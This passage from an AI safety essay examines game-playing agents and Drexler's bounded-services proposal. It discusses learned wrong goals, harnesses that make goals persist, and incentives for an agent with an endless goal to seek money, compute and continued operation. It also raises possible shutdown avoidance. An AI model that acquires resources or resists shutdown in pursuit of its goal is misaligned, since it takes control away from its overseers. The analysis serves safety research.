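None of this shows how often today's game agents learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they acknowledge that these examples are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The case of the misleading partner is stronger evidence because it exposed a fault in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

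### How an accepted goal becomes a lasting one

So far, these game agents have received their goals from outside, and those goals have ended. SIMA 2 waits for its next instruction, and the Argon players did very little in the day after the dragon died. But the Minecraft run shows that it takes little to make an agent's goal last.

Each player called the model about once every 16 seconds on average, and each call had the bounded job of deciding what to do next. The goal lasted across calls because the harness kept calling the model with its instructions and notes. Each call looks like one of Drexler's services, but the whole system behaves like an agent. Drexler allows for this in Section 6, where he says that combinations of services could produce any agent behaviour. Building a system from bounded calls therefore doesn't make the whole system bounded, and somebody still has to decide when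 the calls stop.

A developer could keep the same model and harness but change the goal from killing the Ender Dragon, which ends when the dragon dies, to collecting as many diamonds as possible, which has no end point. This would require no training or new ability. The same change would not work with XLand's agents or AdA, because their goal formats are narrow and their memory lasts only minutes.

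A longer goal also changes what is worth doing along the way. If some preparation takes c hours and then cuts the time for the remaining H hours of work by a fraction p, it pays off when

p · H > c

An hour spent building tools that save 10% of the remaining time is worthwhile only if more than ten hours of work remain. An agent with ten seconds has almost no use for preparation, while the Argon agents built reusable tools and stored supplies, which was simply good play. But for the same reason, an agent with an endless goal outside a game would find money, computing power and continued operation useful, which is why Drexler strongly emphasizes limits.

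The agents' incentive to preserve themselves depended on the situation, as their deaths show: all four were willing to die on purpose when that helped with the goal. An agent that would fail at its goal if someone switched it off would have more reason to avoid shutdown, though the run doesn't test what it would do. According to Exame's *IA do Google morre 605 vezes antes de zerar Minecraft* (2026), the researchers could watch the run and stop it at any time.

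An agent's ability to accept arbitrary goals is therefore not evidence that it pursues any goal without instructions. The danger is that its limits depend on how people use it instead of being built in. AlphaZero can only play its game, whoever runs it, but a general model is limited by an instruction, a time limit, a budget and a set of permissions, all of which can be changed by whoever controls the harness. General agents are also harder to test. A specialist has one goal to check, but nobody can check every instruction a user might type, so a wrongly learned goal could go unnoticed until someone asks for it.

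Drexler's proposal therefore holds up better as advice than as a forecast. Developers had good reasons to build general models, but they can still give those models bounded tasks, fixed budgets and independent judges. In 2019, Ngo similarly found the proposal most valuable as a research agenda.
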